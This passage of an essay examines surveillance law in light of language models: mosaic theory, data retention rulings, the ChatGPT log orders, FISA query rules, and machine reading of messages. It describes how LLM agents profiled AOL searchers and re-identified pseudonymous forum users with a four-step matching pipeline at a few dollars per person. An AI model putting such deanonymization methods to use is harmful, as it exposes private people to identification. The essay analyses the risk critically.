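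The mosaic theory still matters where the individual records have no protection. A defendant whose purchases, payments and number-plate sightings the police have combined can't rely directly on *Chatrie*, and would have to argue that combining them was a search. Just Security notes that the decision also doesn't address data the government buys from brokers. Alito added that one company may now run a customer's phone plan, maps, payments and shopping, and has good commercial reasons to combine the records itself. The company may therefore have already assembled the mosaic when police ask for the records.

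### What language models change

The argument for the mosaic theory depends on the assumption that gathering and interpreting a long series of facts takes a lot of work. Computers made gathering facts easy years ago, but interpretation remained slow because someone had to read the records and notice that the wig and the book were connected. A language model can also read the records and notice such connections.

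In August 2006 AOL published more than 20 million searches by about 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. A blogger recently gave the raw logs to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked for a summary of each user, five to ten users at a time. The blogger selected users only for having searched a lot. Claude wrote a profile of one woman from her 3,349 searches over about three months. The profile covered her approximate age, religion, probable line of work, recent surgery and unhappy marriage, and quoted the searches that supported each conclusion. The blogger read none of the logs until Claude had finished.

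This demonstration has no success rate because the blogger could compare the profiles with the searches but not with the users' lives. Claude tended to assume that each account belonged to one person, and it sometimes refused the task. It had very likely seen the leaked file in training, although when asked it recognised only the most famous users. In another profile, it inferred an inner struggle from searches about Catholic relics and gay male models. One reader objected that the user might simply be a pious gay Catholic. This is the distortion Solove described, and a busy investigator could easily miss it in a confidently worded report.

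*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a more systematic test. AutoProfiler, a 2025 system, uses four language-model agents working together to extract sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts. Its developers reported 85 to 92 per cent accuracy.

The legal theory has a problem if people's expectations of privacy rest on how hard it is to assemble a profile. As inference makes that work easier, those expectations become less reasonable, and the protection shrinks as the danger grows. The Supreme Court answered in *Chatrie* that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could withhold from the government. The protection then depends on what privacy people ought to have, and no longer on how hard surveillance is.

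### Thirty-three bits

Aggregation can also reveal who someone is. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, so 33 bits are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. A detail that is true of a fraction *p* of the remaining candidates supplies −log₂ *p* bits, so a detail that fits one in a hundred supplies about 6.6 bits.

Suppose someone who never gives her name mentions six ordinary things to a chatbot over several weeks. The fractions below are rough guesses, and each is a share of the people who match all the details above it.

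| Detail | Fraction | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a certain city of 2 million | 1 in 4,000 | 12.0 | 2,000,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Is in her late thirties | 1 in 16 | 4.0 | 62,500 |
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 1,250 |
| Has twins | 1 in 60 | 5.9 | 21 |
| Keeps a greyhound | 1 in 200 | 7.6 | 0.1 |

The six details supply about 36 bits of information. The final figure, 0.1, is the number of people we would expect to match all six by chance, so the woman who wrote the messages is probably the only match. If one person in 200 worldwide kept a greyhound, that fact alone would leave 40 million candidates, so it identifies her only because the other five details have already ruled out almost everyone else.

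Details supply less information when they are correlated. Most nurses are women, so if we had learned her job first, her sex would have added only about a fifth of a bit. Even so, three well-chosen facts can be enough to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and sex single out 87 per cent of Americans. There are about 30,000 postcodes and a similar number of possible birth dates, so the three facts together supply up to 31 bits, more than the roughly 28 needed to single out one American.

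To put a name to a unique description, an investigator needs a second source, such as a staff page or a professional profile, that lists some of the same details beside the person's name. Finding that source used to take a skilled person hours.

### Putting names to accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, and used a model to remove names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67 per cent), got 25 wrong and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

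Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists about their work. An earlier researcher, Li, had identified 6 of the 24 scientists he tried. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 who had discussed past research, and judged that it named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. They had to check these matches by hand, so the figures are less certain than those for Hacker News.

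For larger searches, they built a four-step process. A model extracts identifying details from each person's posts. A program turns the details into lists of numbers and finds the accounts whose numbers are most similar. A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system scores its confidence so the operator can discard weak matches.

They used this process to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the matches. The similarity search alone found 4.4 per cent, and an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model reason about the candidates, work that analysts used to do.

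Another of their experiments comes close to measuring aggregation directly. They split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, one from a general film forum and the other from specialist film forums, and tried to match each user's posts across the sets using only the films discussed. When 90 per cent of its guesses were right, the system matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

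These tests were easier than real investigations in some ways. People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn are not trying very hard to hide, and the models may have seen some of the posts in training. Most of the tests also guaranteed that the right person was among the candidates. An investigator usually can't know that, and the accuracy of the guesses depends heavily on it:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

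Here π is the share of searches in which the right person is among the candidates. When the right person is present, *T* is how often the system names them and *M* is how often it names someone else. When the right person is absent, *F* is how often it names somebody anyway. Suppose *T* is 50 per cent, *M* is 2 per cent and *F* is 1 per cent. If the right person is always present, 96 per cent of the names are correct. If the right person is present in only one search in a hundred, 33 per cent are correct, and the rest belong to people who have nothing to do with the account.

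A careful operator can reduce these errors by making the system guess less often. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, their method could find about 9 per cent of the true matches, with 90 per cent of its guesses correct. An operator in a hurry might accept more errors in exchange for a longer list of possible matches.

The scientists' transcripts show that removing names can offer little protection. In *Chatrie*, Google withheld names until the last step, which looked like a safeguard. But a provider that hands over unnamed conversations may let anyone willing to spend a few dollars on each identify many of the people who wrote them.

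## Stored data: whether the power to search is itself surveillance

A provider that keeps every conversation for a month has the material to build a profile of each user, even if nobody ever does. People who argue about whether this is already surveillance often mean different things. Some object to the storage itself, some to the provider's ability to search what it stores, and some only to the searches.

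### Bulk collection and dragnet capability

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The next year, the US president issued a directive asking whether software could replace bulk collection with targeted collection. It defined bulk collection as gathering large quantities of data without using "discriminants", such as names or search terms. By that definition, an agency that stored everything connected with Syria would be doing targeted collection, because "Syria" is a search term.

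The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) uses a better definition: collection is bulk if a significant portion of the stored data concerns people who were not targets when the agency collected it. The test is the proportion of such data, not the size of the database. The report acknowledges that "significant" is imprecise and that no sharp line separates bulk from targeted collection.

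Suppose a chatbot company with ten million users keeps all their chats for 30 days and is investigating 500 accounts for fraud or abuse. The other 99.995 per cent of users are not targets, so by proportion this is clearly bulk collection. However, the committee's definition covers only data on government-controlled computers, so records that stay with a phone company don't count as collected until the government queries them and stores the answer. That limit was sensible for an inquiry into spy agencies, but the proportion test is just as useful for data held by a private company. It does also cover many ordinary businesses, since banks, hospitals and email hosts suspect very few of their customers.

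The term "bulk collection" therefore describes whose data is stored, but not what the holder can do with it. Dragnet capability is the standing power to run a dragnet cheaply over a population, whether or not anyone uses it. A company has this power if it can reach the data, can afford to search it by description, and can start the search without a key or permission that someone else controls. An approval rule that the company can waive for itself doesn't remove the capability.

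| Case | Bulk collection | Dragnet capability | Dragnet run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps readable chats for a month and never searches them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provider stores all chats, but only users hold the keys | Yes | No | No |
| Provider deletes each chat after answering, but could check live messages against any description | No | Yes | No |
| Provider searches all stored chats for likely leakers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

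The capability can also grow while the data stays the same. If each of the ten million users exchanges 20,000 words a month with the chatbot, people reading 250 words a minute would need about 13 million hours to read one month's words, or a year's work for about 6,700 full-time staff. A small language model that costs 10 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) could process the same text for about $27,000. A company that stored its users' messages years ago, when nobody could afford to read them all, may have acquired a dragnet capability without deciding to.

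### Retention as an interference

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held for more than a decade that compulsory storage intrudes on people's rights even if nobody looks at the data. A 2006 directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court held that this duty itself interfered with the right to privacy, and that official access to the records was a further interference. The court said it did not matter whether the information was sensitive or whether anyone had been inconvenienced.

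Governments can justify an interference if it is necessary and proportionate. The directive failed that test because it covered practically the entire European population, including people without even a remote link to serious crime. It also set no objective limits on access and did not require a court or independent body to approve it beforehand.

The judges found that the directive did not damage the "essence" of the right to privacy, because it did not let anyone learn the content of communications. EU law does not allow governments to override the essence of a right, however good their reasons. Chat logs consist almost entirely of content, so a law requiring AI companies to keep everyone's chats for the police would be harder to defend than the directive the court struck down.

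The CJEU has since allowed many exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (October 2020), it repeated that retention interferes with people's rights whether or not anyone later uses the data. But it let governments order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited period during a genuine and serious threat to national security, subject to independent review. It also allowed retention targeted at particular places or categories of people, and general retention of the IP addresses from which people connect to the internet. Authorities may not use records kept for national security to prosecute ordinary crimes.

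The court relaxed its position further in April 2024, in a case about a French agency that pursued illegal downloaders. According to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*, the court held that storing everyone's IP addresses need not be a serious interference. Companies must keep the addresses in "genuinely watertight" separation from other data, so that nobody can combine the records into a picture of someone's private life. If they do, a government can require the storage even to fight minor offences.

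In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, proposed extending this approach to all traffic and location data. He still thought the Belgian law before the court was unlawful, partly because it did not require any such separation (CJEU, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (2026), the digital-rights campaigners Berthélémy and Lund urge the judges to reject it. They point out that France and Denmark have in practice made their national security exceptions permanent, and that Belgium's "targeted" retention covers almost the whole country.

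Watertight separation leaves bulk collection in place but reduces the dragnet capability. It is sensible for a court to reward this if the separation holds. Such separation would be very hard to apply to chats, however, because one message can contain a user's name, street and diagnosis.

The CJEU's rulings also concern laws that force companies to store data. A provider that keeps chats for its own purposes has to follow the EU's general data protection rules, but it isn't being forced to store data as the phone companies in these cases were.

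### Regulating use instead

Other lawyers would allow more storage and put strict rules on how the data is used afterwards. Kerr (2011) argues for this in *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law*, using an invented programme called MONITOR. In 2030, after a terrorist threat, the US government makes every subway passenger enter with a fingerprint-activated card, and stores every journey. The system catches seven men on their way to bomb trains in Chicago. The FBI then gets permission to use the fingerprints for serious crimes, and later uses them for mail fraud and tax evasion too. One official flags his wife as a "person of interest" so he can follow her around Washington.

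Kerr concludes that the law should allow fairly wide collection but strictly limit use and disclosure. He argues that computers find valuable patterns by combining large amounts of data that is not very intrusive in itself, which they can't do if the data was never collected. He would still regulate collection and close down programmes that don't work, and he concedes that a government can't misuse evidence it never had.

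The best argument for storage is that investigators often learn whom to look for only after the event. The National Research Council found that no software can fully replace bulk collection when analysts need to examine a newly discovered target's past. An AI provider has the same problem. If police arrest someone for preparing a poison, the provider may want to see the responses he got from its model three weeks earlier, when it had no reason to single him out.

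Robert Litt, then the top lawyer in the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, went further than Kerr. The NSA had copied records of Americans' phone calls in bulk from phone companies, and its analysts could search them only for numbers linked to a suspected terrorist's number. In *The Fourth Amendment in the Information Age* (2016), Litt asked what harm a person suffers if her call records sit "on two computers instead of one". He argued that officials saw only a tiny fraction of the data and that critics mostly complained about what the NSA could do with the rest. He wanted courts to judge what the government actually does with the data and how well its rules control that use.

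The history of the phone programme makes this less reassuring. The National Research Council reports that NSA analysts searched the records without the required suspicion, in some instances for several years, because the agency and its supervising court understood the word "archive" differently. The restriction could fail without anyone acting in bad faith, and the misunderstanding exposed people only because the NSA held their records.

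Stronger use restrictions are possible. Lawfare notes that from 2014 the government needed court approval before searching the phone records, and that there is no evidence this hindered its work. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), allowing bulk interception in principle if there are safeguards at every stage. Use restrictions can also apply to searches under a warrant. Kerr (2015), in *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence*, argues that agents may have to seize a whole computer to find the files a warrant describes, but that it is ordinarily unreasonable to use anything else they find on it.

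### Power that nobody uses

Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the American party) would reject Litt's assumption that unused data does no harm. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. He calls this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order, but the slave still depends on his goodwill and has good reason to flatter him.

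The argument also applies to surveillance. Someone who knows another person's secrets can expose her, report her or pressure her. A provider with a dragnet capability can learn any user's secrets whenever it likes. If nobody outside the company can stop it or hold it accountable for a search, its users depend on its goodwill even before it searches anything. In James Otis's story about the customs officer Ware, a magistrate who knew what Ware's writ allowed had a reason to go easy on him before Ware searched anyone's house.

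People have unused power over each other all the time, but republicans object only to power that its holder can use without answering to anyone. A locksmith could let himself into most of the houses in his town, but he would go to prison for it. The republican argument therefore allows a provider to keep some data if someone outside the company can refuse a search, inspect the records of past searches and impose a penalty. A privacy policy isn't enough, because the company can rewrite it.

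The argument is less helpful on questions of degree, such as how much worse it is to hold ten years of chats than ten days, or how to weigh users' dependence on the provider against a poisoning that stored chats might help to solve. A user's freedom to leave also weakens the provider's power over her, but mostly over what she types in future, because her old chats remain stored until the company deletes them.

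### Whether people change their behaviour

If people censor themselves because someone could read their messages, an unused power to search does practical as well as moral harm. The CJEU has relied on the claim that they do, without measuring the effect. In 2014 the judges wrote only that it was "not inconceivable" that data retention affected how people used their phones and the internet. In 2020 they cited that passage to support a firmer statement, that retention is liable to deter people from expressing themselves.

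Jonathon Penney's "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" (2016) is one of the best-known attempts to measure the chilling effect of surveillance. Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents. Views fell by about 20 per cent. The study measured what people did, which is better evidence than a survey asking whether surveillance bothers them.

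But everyone heard the news at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and interest in terrorism could have fallen that summer for other reasons. Page views also can't show whether the missing readers were frightened or found the same information elsewhere. And Snowden revealed both what the NSA could do and what it was doing, so the drop can't show that an unused capability deters anyone.

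A cleaner test on chatbot users would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly tell some users that the company stores their chats, others that staff may read them, and the rest nothing, and then compare how many in each group ask about health, crime or politics. The difference between the first and third groups would be the effect of storage alone. But the test would measure only users' first reaction to a notice, which they may soon forget.

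### The ChatGPT logs

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's conversations as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs, including those in chats that users had deleted (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, 2025). The order conflicted with OpenAI's standard policy of deleting unsaved chats after 30 days (Gülen, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, 2025).

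District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

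The publishers also asked for copies of chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The company had randomly sampled them from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business customers. OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those. Wang refused, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs.

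Most of the 20 million chats didn't depend on the preservation order, though some press reports confused the two sets of orders. Anything a user had deleted before the spring of 2025 should already have been gone when Wang issued the preservation order. Most of the sampled chats probably survived because their users had left them in their histories.

On the CJEU's reasoning, the preservation order interfered with users' rights on the day it took effect, even if nobody ever read a deleted chat. Stein's inference about infringers would be a weak justification before that court, because it applies to a small share of users and the order covered nearly all of them. This seems right to me. Someone who deletes a conversation about her divorce loses something when the company has to keep it, and nothing she did connects her to a copyright dispute.

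For Litt, the harm could begin only when the publishers' lawyers received the chats, and the question would be how well the court controlled what the lawyers did with them. Wang relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. The order is a use restriction that a judge can enforce. Removing names is a weaker safeguard, as the re-identified interviews with scientists showed. OpenAI's proposed search would have returned far fewer chats, but lawyers measuring how often ChatGPT copies articles also need to see chats in which it didn't.

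The case also exposes a gap in the use-restriction approach, because OpenAI's promises about how it would use the chats could not bind a court. Kerr gives the example of US tax returns, which the tax authority generally can't pass to the FBI for criminal investigations. That protection works because it is in a statute, and chat logs have no protection as strong against a civil lawsuit.

A republican would find the court less troubling than a company acting alone, because judges give public reasons and the parties can appeal. But the users were not parties, and OpenAI, which argued for their privacy, also had its own reasons to keep the logs from the publishers.

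Suppose there had been no lawsuit, and a provider that kept chats only to investigate abuse changed its policy so that managers could search them to find leakers. The CJEU's rule that officials may use retained data only for the purpose that justified keeping it would be a good model for forbidding this. Kerr's approach would also forbid it, provided the original limit was in a law or a contract that the provider couldn't change on its own. If the limit was only in the provider's policy, Pettit would say the users had been relying on the provider's goodwill all along.

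Deletion is the only limit that a new policy or court order cannot reverse. A provider that deletes chats after 30 days has at most a month of them to hand over when a demand arrives, while one that keeps them for three years has about 36 times as much, regardless of what it promised users when they typed them.

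## Whether being read by a machine counts as being searched

Suppose a provider runs a classifier over every message its ten million users send in a week. The classifier flags 400 accounts, and an employee reads the flagged messages from 40 of them. The provider has searched ten million people if machine reading counts as a search, but only 40 if a search requires a human reader. The other 360 flagged users are harder to categorize, because nobody has read their messages but their names are now on a list.

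The Supreme Court left this question open in *Chatrie*. The fullest official answer comes from a court that works mostly in secret.

### The surveillance court's answer

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules that spy agencies follow under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let the agencies obtain foreigners' messages, including their correspondence with Americans, from American companies without individual warrants. The law lapsed in June 2026 (Masnick and Cushing, 2026), but according to the privacy group EPIC, an order from the court keeps the programme running. Analysts must record a reason before each query of the stored messages. Lawfare reports that in *United States v. Hasbajrami* a federal judge held that such queries also need their own approval.

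All these rules depend on what counts as a query. The law defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve the messages or the data about them. In 2023 the NSA asked the court to approve new rules that left "processing" out of this definition. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, gives the wording. The examples in the last column apply it to a chatbot company.

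| Wording | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any action necessary to convert raw information "into an intelligible form" | Processing, so not a query | Transcribing voice messages |
| "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information" | Processing, so not a query | Tagging every chat by topic or apparent intent |
| An action that "presents information for human inspection" | Not processing, so it can be a query | Showing a reviewer the flagged chats |
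| An action that, without human inspection, "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, analysis or prevention | Not processing, so it can be a query | Closing flagged accounts automatically |

The clause about intelligible form is modest. Intercepted data can arrive in fragments that a computer has to reassemble before anyone can read them. *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, explains that analysts often can't run a query until some processing is done.

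The clause about machine-initiated actions is much broader. It doesn't require the action to be necessary for anything, and "label" could describe a language model marking each message with a guess about what the sender is planning. The exception for affirmative use also has a gap. Read literally, it applies only to software that both produces information and uses it, so a program that compiles a list of suspects and leaves it unread on a server would still count as processing.

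The court approved the rules in April 2023. It treated everything from the search terms to the retrieved record as one action, centered on retrieval. In its view, privacy is at stake only when someone receives information about an American or the government uses it. It made no difference to the court whether a person or an algorithm inspected the data. Processing only put the data into a form that someone could query later.

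The court also considered a classified NSA system that automatically draws smaller datasets from a larger pool. It found this wasn't a query, because analysts still had to follow the query rules to look inside the smaller sets. Those sets were also less likely to contain Americans' information, so the court thought the processing might even protect privacy.

A year later the court approved a CIA tool on similar reasoning. The tool mines data as soon as it arrives, which ODNI (2024) describes as processing "in a manner that does not involve a query". An analyst has to switch the tool on when submitting a query, and it then returns only material related to the query's terms. The published opinion is redacted, so outsiders can't check what the tool infers about people before anyone submits a query.

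The boundary between organising data and querying it has already caused problems for the FBI. One of its tools let staff pick a case file from a menu and review the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the Justice Department found these selections were queries of raw data rather than a way of sorting earlier results. The FBI switched the tool off. In March 2026, according to a *New York Times* report that Nextgov/FCW could not confirm, the court ruled that narrowing a foreign target's results to one American's messages counts as a query about the American. The government has not published that ruling, and in November EPIC sued for its release.

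Liza Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, told The American Prospect (2026) that Congress should redefine "query" to cover any search made to find Americans' information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". Her definition would cover filters but probably not an index or a set of labels, because software creates those for every message before anyone is looking for a particular American.

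### Indexing words and indexing meanings

The tools are secret, but according to the note they probably resemble a search engine with a language model built in. This is an inference from the unredacted parts of the rulings, official reports and leaked documents. If it is right, the agencies now index meanings instead of words.

A keyword index works like the one at the back of a book. For each word, it lists every document that contains the word, and a search for "leak" fetches that list. The list will include a man's complaint about a leak in his kitchen tap but miss a woman's message that reads, "I'm sending the board minutes to a reporter tonight."

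To index by meaning, a model converts each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the query in the same way. The program then ranks the messages by how close they are to the query. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for revealing secrets and one for plumbing. The query "planning a leak to the press" might become (0.9, 0.1), the woman's message (0.8, 0) and the man's (0.1, 0.9). Her message scores 0.99 and his scores 0.22. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no meaning a person could name.

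A keyword index records only which words people used, while an index by meaning stores a model's interpretation of every message, made before anyone had a reason to interpret it. A message either contains the word "leak" or doesn't, but a search by meaning scores every message by its similarity to the query, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 could expose thousands more people for the same query.

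Labels make the problem more serious. If a model tags messages as "possible leaker" when they arrive, an analyst can later find all the tagged messages with one search term. The court would still treat that retrieval as a query, and the analyst would need a reason for it. But the query rules would not cover the earlier and harder step, in which the model screened everyone's messages without anyone needing a reason.

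### When a machine acts without showing anyone

The surveillance court thought that processing intrudes on privacy less than human review does, but it didn't explain why. The note proposes "human observability" as the reason. Courts should ask whether a system can, by itself, make protected information observable, and examine the system more strictly if it can. If it can't, the information inside is inert, however much the software rearranges it. Observability only determines whether a court has anything to consider, not whether the system is unlawful.

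The idea draws on Orin Kerr's argument that no intrusion occurs until private information reaches a human observer. Kerr leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because their workings are hard to inspect. The note proposes applying the test to them anyway, on the grounds that courts can ignore the system's inner workings and look at its output.

The hardest case for any test based on human observers is a machine that acts on what it reads without showing it to anybody. The surveillance court gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list with no person involved. Under the NSA's definition, adding the name is an affirmative use for a preventative purpose, not processing, so the software has to satisfy the rules for queries. Those rules require a factual reason before anyone looks at the data. The note's author doubts that current AI systems could give one without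 looking first, so the rules probably prevent fully automatic action for now.

The observability test gives the same result because the new entry on the no-fly list counts as observable. This seems strained to me, since people can see that the traveller is on the list but not the message that put her there.

Suppose a provider's software gives worse answers to users it classes as troublemakers. No employee sees the classification, and the users never notice the difference. If the worse answers count as observable, so does almost anything a computer produces, and the test excludes very little. But if they don't count, the users have no complaint, even though the company has read their messages and penalised them for what it found. The court's wording, affirmative use, is the better test for automatic action. It handles this case more simply, because the software has used what it inferred about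 the users.

Kerr argued in "Searches and Seizures in a Digital World" (2005) that a search of stored data occurs when a person sees the data or information about the data. A flag is such information, so when a reviewer looks at the list of 400 accounts, the company has learned something about all 400 users, even if the reviewer opens only 40. The number of accounts returned is therefore a better count of the people searched than the number opened. The same reasoning can apply to statistics. A manager who learns that all eight members of a team show signs of disloyalty has learned something about each of them without seeing any messages.

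Neither test covers a list that nobody has looked at. By the court's reasoning, nothing has happened yet to the people on it. Under Philip Pettit's account of domination, unchecked power is objectionable even when nobody uses it, so the list would already be a harm, since anyone with access could see within seconds whom the software has flagged.

### Posner and his critics

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gave the best-known defence of machine reading in *The Washington Post* in December 2005, just after newspapers revealed that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. He argued that computers had to sift the data first because there was far too much for officers to read. In his view, the sifting could not invade privacy because "a computer is not a sentient being", and it protected privacy by keeping most of the data away from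 human readers. He thought the only valid reason to forbid officers to read what the computers selected was the fear that the government would use it to blackmail or intimidate its political enemies.

Posner was right that a good filter spares most people from human readers. If the realistic alternative is analysts opening messages at random, almost everyone is better off with the filter. But a provider without a classifier would usually read only the few chats that users reported, so adding one exposes people whom nobody would otherwise have examined.

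The point about sentience is weaker. A search can harm someone through what the searcher learns and then does, whatever the searcher experiences while reading. An officer who reads a letter and forgets it does less damage than a program that reads the same letter and cancels the writer's visa. It would also be odd if proof that language models are conscious turned a harmless scan into an invasion of privacy.

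In *Smith v. Maryland*, the case about dialled numbers, the Supreme Court thought it made no difference that automatic equipment had replaced the human operator. The law professor Matthew Tokson disagreed in "Automation and the Fourth Amendment" (2011). He argued that people who send an email through a provider's servers have not shown it to anybody, so they can still reasonably expect that no human will read it, and the police should need a warrant.

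Tokson and Posner both hold that people lose privacy only when another human sees their information. Posner used the idea to excuse government scanning, while Tokson used it to preserve the rights of people whose providers scan their data. If being read by a machine doesn't take away a user's privacy, it can't take away their rights either, so a government lawyer can't consistently argue that a message loses its privacy when it passes through Google's computers but keeps it when it passes through the NSA's.

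The security researcher Bruce Schneier rejected the premise in "Surveillance by Algorithm" (2014). He compared a computer with a dog. Most people don't mind if a dog sees them undressed, because the dog won't remember the details and can't tell anyone. A computer keeps a record that its owner can consult later, and the owner can have the computer act on what it found. This seems to me the best reply to Posner, because it doesn't depend on whether a computer understands anything. By the same reasoning, a spam filter that sorts a message into a folder and keeps no other record seems fairly harmless, because it is quite close to the dog.

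### Dogs and hashes

American courts have a separate reason for permitting some scans. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While the trooper wrote a warning, a second officer walked a drug-detection dog around the car. The dog alerted at the boot, where the officers found marijuana. The Supreme Court held that the sniff did not violate the Fourth Amendment. It reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband and that the sniff could reveal nothing else. It contrasted the sniff with a thermal imager aimed at a house, which might show when someone inside was taking a bath.

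The argument works only if the test gives a yes-or-no answer, a "yes" reliably means contraband, and possessing the thing is itself illegal. Justice David Souter disputed the second condition in his dissent. He called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and cited a study in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time in artificial tests. A false alert leads officers to search an innocent driver's luggage.

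Hash matching comes much closer to meeting these conditions. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one pixel of an image changes its hash. Providers compare the hashes of users' files with a list of hashes from known images of child sexual abuse. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files have the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A company that compared 10 billion photos with a list of 10 million images would make 10¹⁷ comparisons and could still expect practically no accidental matches.

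Many companies also use looser hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, that still match after someone resizes or slightly edits an image. These can occasionally match a different picture. Either kind of match can also be wrong because somebody put an innocent image on the list.

The main legal dispute has been over what happens after a match. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter stopped an email because one of its four attached images matched a known hash. AOL sent the email and all four images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, where an analyst opened them all. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Center was part of the government or its agent. It also held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's private search, because AOL knew only that one image matched, and the email and the other three images could have contained anything.

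Later courts disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open the matched file. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) held that they do not. They reasoned that a match made it almost certain what the file showed, so opening it only confirmed what the provider had already found. The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) required a warrant because no Google employee had looked at Wilson's files, only at matching images earlier, and the agent who opened them learned far more than he could from Google's brief label. The Second Circuit took a similar view in *United States v. Maher* (2024) but admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

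All these cases concern steps taken after the provider's scan. The courts generally treated the scan as a private company's own act, outside the Fourth Amendment. The cases therefore don't establish that the government could run the same scan itself, although there is an argument from *Caballes* that it could.

### A classifier that judges intent

A classifier that flags users who "seem to be planning a poisoning" doesn't meet the conditions that made the dog sniff acceptable in *Caballes*. The company that runs it may still see it as similar to a sniffer dog, because it often gives a simple yes or no and leaves most people alone.

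A classifier makes mistakes that a hash match can't, because it judges material that is new to it, while a hash match only finds copies of files already on a list. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures to show the doctor. Google's classifier for new abuse images flagged the photos, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but *The New York Times* found in 2022 that Google still refused to restore the account.

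The classifier also has to interpret what a person meant, because a novelist may type the same sentence as someone planning a poisoning. Matching a file to a known image requires no such judgment, and a second program can repeat the comparison and get the same answer. Most of the text that the classifier flags is also legal. When a novelist is wrongly flagged, a stranger learns what she is writing about, and possibly that she was classified as dangerous.

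In private-search cases, the circuits that disagree about hash matches should agree that police need a warrant to read a chat that a provider sent them after a classifier flagged it, if no employee had read it. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, police would need a warrant because an officer would learn far more from reading the chat than from the classifier's label. They would probably need one under the Fifth and Sixth Circuits' reasoning as well, because a classifier's guess about intent doesn't make the contents of a chat almost certain.

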